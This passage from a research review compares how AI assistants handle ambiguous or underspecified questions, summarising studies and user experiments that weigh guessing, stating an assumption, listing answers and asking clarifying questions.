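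Srikanth and colleagues generated a list of possible readings for each of 500 questions and checked which ones each answer addressed. A typical human answer addressed 44% of the readings and a typical model answer 77%, even though the prompt limited the models to five sentences. This is compatible with the evidence of silent commitment on trivia questions, because the questions in this study call for a paragraph-length answer. An answer also counted as addressing a reading if any passage in it was relevant, so a blended answer could score highly. In a sample of the generated readings, annotators judged about a quarter unsound.

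The askers never saw the model answers, so nobody knows whether the broader coverage would have satisfied more of them. It might have. When human answers were spread over many readings, askers who gave feedback were more likely to say an answer had met their need, sometimes because it raised a point they hadn't considered. But only about 7% of comments received a reply from the asker, and about four in five of those replies gave no clear verdict.

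### Dominance of one reading

Zamani and colleagues studied how often Bing users clicked on a panel that asked a clarifying question. They separated ambiguous queries, which have distinct meanings, from "faceted" queries, which have one subject but several aspects a user might care about. The click rate was 30% below average for ambiguous queries and 52% above average for faceted ones. The researchers think the top search results usually cover an ambiguous query's dominant meaning, so most users go straight to those results and skip the question.

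There were exceptions. When Bing showed the question "What version of Windows are you looking for?", "Windows 10" received more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions, yet the panel was popular. Zamani and colleagues think some users notice an ambiguity only after typing the query, and that these users all have the same version in mind and are glad to specify it.

Bing users can ignore the panel and still get results, so the panel is closer to a main answer with a brief alternative than to a chat model's clarifying question, which withholds the answer until the user replies. If many people skip the optional question because the results already suit them, requiring a reply would delay them unnecessarily. The click data therefore gives some support to answering a dominant reading immediately and keeping the others available.

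Searches in which people used the panel showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall, as measured by how often users left a page quickly or rephrased the query. Zamani and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because Bing doesn't show the panel for many queries. Users also choose whether to click on it.

A dominant reading helps only if the model identifies it. Srikanth and colleagues found that when people agreed on what a question meant, models often chose a different reading or were spread across several. Most people took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about how the asker was drinking, but the models wrote about the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

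### Length of each answer

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or having a smart lock installed. Half first answered two clarifying questions, such as whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. The other half received a recommendation immediately, with those preferences filled in at random. Every recommendation was about 200 words long. The requests were missing details rather than ambiguous, but the assistant faced the same choice between guessing and asking.

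| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Answers for which they requested a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |

The 26 seconds saved don't include the time spent answering the questions, so asking may not have saved any time overall. Participants did say the questions took little effort.

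The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much reading time extra text adds. Participants who weren't asked anything spent about 0.4 seconds per word. At that rate, a second 200-word recommendation would take another 80 seconds, while 15 words about the Louisville women's team would take 6. Trivia answers probably take less time per word, because the participants were checking a plan against a list of requirements. Covering a second interpretation still adds much more time when the answer is a page than when it is a sentence. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a response that gave two full recommendations.

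Listening makes length more of a burden. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, had people decide whether to accept a system's answers to factual questions, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with evidence from Wikipedia, which people either read or heard. The table shows how often they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, with 75 people in each group:

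| Evidence | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, about 15 seconds of speech | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| A passage, 30 to 40 seconds of speech | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Nearly 65% of listeners found the passage too long, while more than 85% of readers thought it was the right length. Compression didn't solve the problem. When a summary was as long as the single sentence but held more information, listeners answered with only 71.3% accuracy and more often rated it as long. A spoken list that packs several answers into one sentence may have the same problem, and a listener can't skip to the relevant part. This is an inference, since González and colleagues removed ambiguous questions before the test.

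People also imagine good voice assistants as brief. For *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021), 205 people wrote conversations with an ideal assistant. In search tasks, the assistant used about 32 words over 2.8 turns, or 11 words per turn, and asked about 1.5 questions, some of which were presumably offers of further help rather than clarifying questions. At 10 words, "Do you mean the men's team or the women's team?" would fit this pattern, as would the 9-word list of the Louisville records, but the 20-word version would not.

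People often cite small screens as a reason to ask a clarifying question instead of listing every answer. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* makes this argument too, but its preference test didn't compare devices.

### Cost of error

Zheng and colleagues found that asking clarifying questions can make people more likely to accept faulty recommendations, even though the risk of a serious error is normally a reason to ask. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. One, for example, was a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one. People who had answered clarifying questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who hadn't.

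People who had been asked questions accepted 60% of mistaken recommendations when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. They seem to have treated the topics they were asked about as settled. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% compared with 61%), so the questions made them more accepting in general without making them worse at telling good answers from bad. Their choices had no real consequences for them, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

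The earlier expected-value calculations left this effect out. In the medicine example, a wrong dose loses 400 points. Suppose one answer in ten contains an unrelated mistake of the same size. If asking lets 13 more of every 100 such mistakes through, it loses an average of 5.2 points (0.1 × 0.13 × 400) on top of the 20 for the question itself. If 5% of users mean a child, the score for asking then drops from 76.5 to 71.3, just below the 71.5 for silently answering for an adult.

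Evidence from health data mildly favours asking the user to clarify. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about readings from a glucose monitor. On 63 ambiguous questions for each of four people with diabetes, one round of clarification raised F1 by an average of 5.5 points over a fixed interpretation. It lowered the score for one person, apparently because the reply led the agent to narrow the question too far. The replies came from a program with access to the structure of the data, and real patients may be less precise.

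In programming, a wrong guess can become harder to fix over time because, as *CONTRA* (2026) points out, later code may depend on a mistaken assumption that nobody noticed. Other agents act directly on the world, and *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) notes that a payment or an email may be impossible to take back.

An agent can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined underspecified software tasks with a simulated user, warns that surplus questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant replies, which can cancel out the benefit of what it learns. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts that placed different values on the user's time, describing the user as a supervisor, as someone busy but available, or as an executive who shouldn't be disturbed.

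The agent asked most often (0.99 questions per attempt) when the missing information was critical and the user was a supervisor, and least often (0.22) when the gap was harmless and the user was an executive. Each question to the executive also brought a larger gain than each question to the supervisor, so the agent rationed its questions sensibly. But it completed less of the executive's work, passing 56% of the checkpoints in its tasks, compared with 64.9% for the supervisor.

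An agent could instead state its assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of generated code and found at least two unstated assumptions in every task, with an average of 3.8. They involved data formats, error handling and security, among other things. Reading four lines above the code would take a developer less effort than answering four questions, but the count doesn't show whether developers would read those lines and spot the wrong assumption.

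### Ease of correction

If a user can put a wrong guess right in one message, guessing costs little. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured this with a simulated user who has a fixed set of preferences, just enough to single out one reading:

1. The model receives the ambiguous request and either answers or asks a question.
2. If the answer conflicts with a preference, the user states that preference. After "Two", for example, the user might reply "I meant the women's team."
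3. If the model asks about a preference, the user supplies it. If the question is about something else, the user tells the model to use its best judgment.
4. The conversation ends when the answer fits all the preferences, or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues counted three signs of dissatisfaction: wrong assumptions that the user had to correct, repeated clarifying questions and irrelevant ones. They tested GPT-5.4 with no guidance on ambiguity, with an instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, and with a longer prompt refined to reduce all three. The fourth column below divides the added turns by the number of wrong assumptions avoided, both relative to no guidance:

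| Task and instruction | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Turns | Added turns per wrong assumption avoided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no guidance | 0.81 | 1.90 | – | 63.5% |
| AmbigQA, told to ask | 0.28 | 4.20 | 4.3 | 59.8% |
| AmbigQA, refined prompt | 0.68 | 2.10 | 1.5 | 64.7% |
| Ambrosia, no guidance | 0.89 | 1.84 | – | 66.2% |
| Ambrosia, told to ask | 0.34 | 3.33 | 2.7 | 61.7% |
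| Ambrosia, refined prompt | 0.68 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 68.7% |
| Charts, no guidance | 1.16 | 1.83 | – | 69.5% |
| Charts, told to ask | 0.73 | 2.30 | 1.1 | 70.1% |
| Charts, refined prompt | 0.93 | 2.05 | 1.0 | 69.3% |

Without guidance, a typical AmbigQA conversation was a guess, a correction and a second answer. Telling the model to ask for clarification removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the conversation's length and accuracy fell slightly. At 20 points per turn, as in the Louisville example, the 4.3 added turns lose 86 points. Asking would be worthwhile only if a wrong guess did more than 86 points of harm beyond the turn needed to correct it, which is plausible for a question about a medicine but not for one about a basketball score.

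Much of that downside came from bad questions. On AmbigQA, telling the model to ask questions increased the number of repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. Sometimes the model asked for confirmation after it had worked out what the user meant, and sometimes it kept asking about finer details of a point the user had already settled. The refined prompt avoided most of this, although Dutta and colleagues had developed it on conversations from the same three test sets.

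The test put guessing at a disadvantage because it used every reading of every question equally often. A model that always answered the same reading of a question could be right first time in at most 31% of the AmbigQA conversations. If most users mean the most likely reading, as in the 95/5 case, fewer guesses need correcting.

More importantly, the test made guessing look better than it is, because the simulated user notices every wrong assumption. A real person would often miss one, for example if the model answered the Louisville question with only "Two". A wrong assumption is often easier to see in a chart or shopping list. The AmbigQA finding that guessing does little harm therefore applies only when the model states its assumption or the user would recognise a wrong answer.

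Correction also works less well when it comes late. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests one at a time completed only about half of the chains, because later work built on unnoticed mistakes. Asking the agents to review the code barely helped, since they could hardly tell correct code from incorrect code. One outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not. Not all the mistakes were misread requests, but an unnoticed misreading would presumably affect later work in the same way.

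### Combinations without evidence

The next table shows the kind of evidence for each strategy in each circumstance. "Indirect" means the researchers measured something related, such as clicks on an optional question.

| Circumstance | Silent commitment | Stated assumption | Enumeration | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many readings | None | None | Annotators' preferences | Annotators' preferences, search data |
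| One dominant reading | Indirect, from search data | None | None | Indirect, from search data |
| Long answers | Real users | None | None | Real users |
| Voice | None | None | Indirect, from spoken evidence | Indirect, from imagined dialogues |
| Small screens | None | None | None | None |
| Costly errors | Simulated users | None | None | Real and simulated users |
| Easy correction | Simulated users | None | None | Simulated users |

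There is little evidence about enumeration because researchers have mostly compared asking for clarification with guessing. Dutta and colleagues deliberately excluded it. They treat a response with several answers as several assumptions in a row, so an enumeration that gave the user the right answer in one turn would still look like a series of wrong guesses.

The empty column for stated assumptions is more surprising, because this strategy scored almost as well as enumeration in the expected-value calculation for the Louisville example, and OpenAI recommends it to its models. The calculation assumed that users who meant the women's team would notice the words "Assuming you mean the men's team" and ask again. No published experiment seems to have measured how many users do so.
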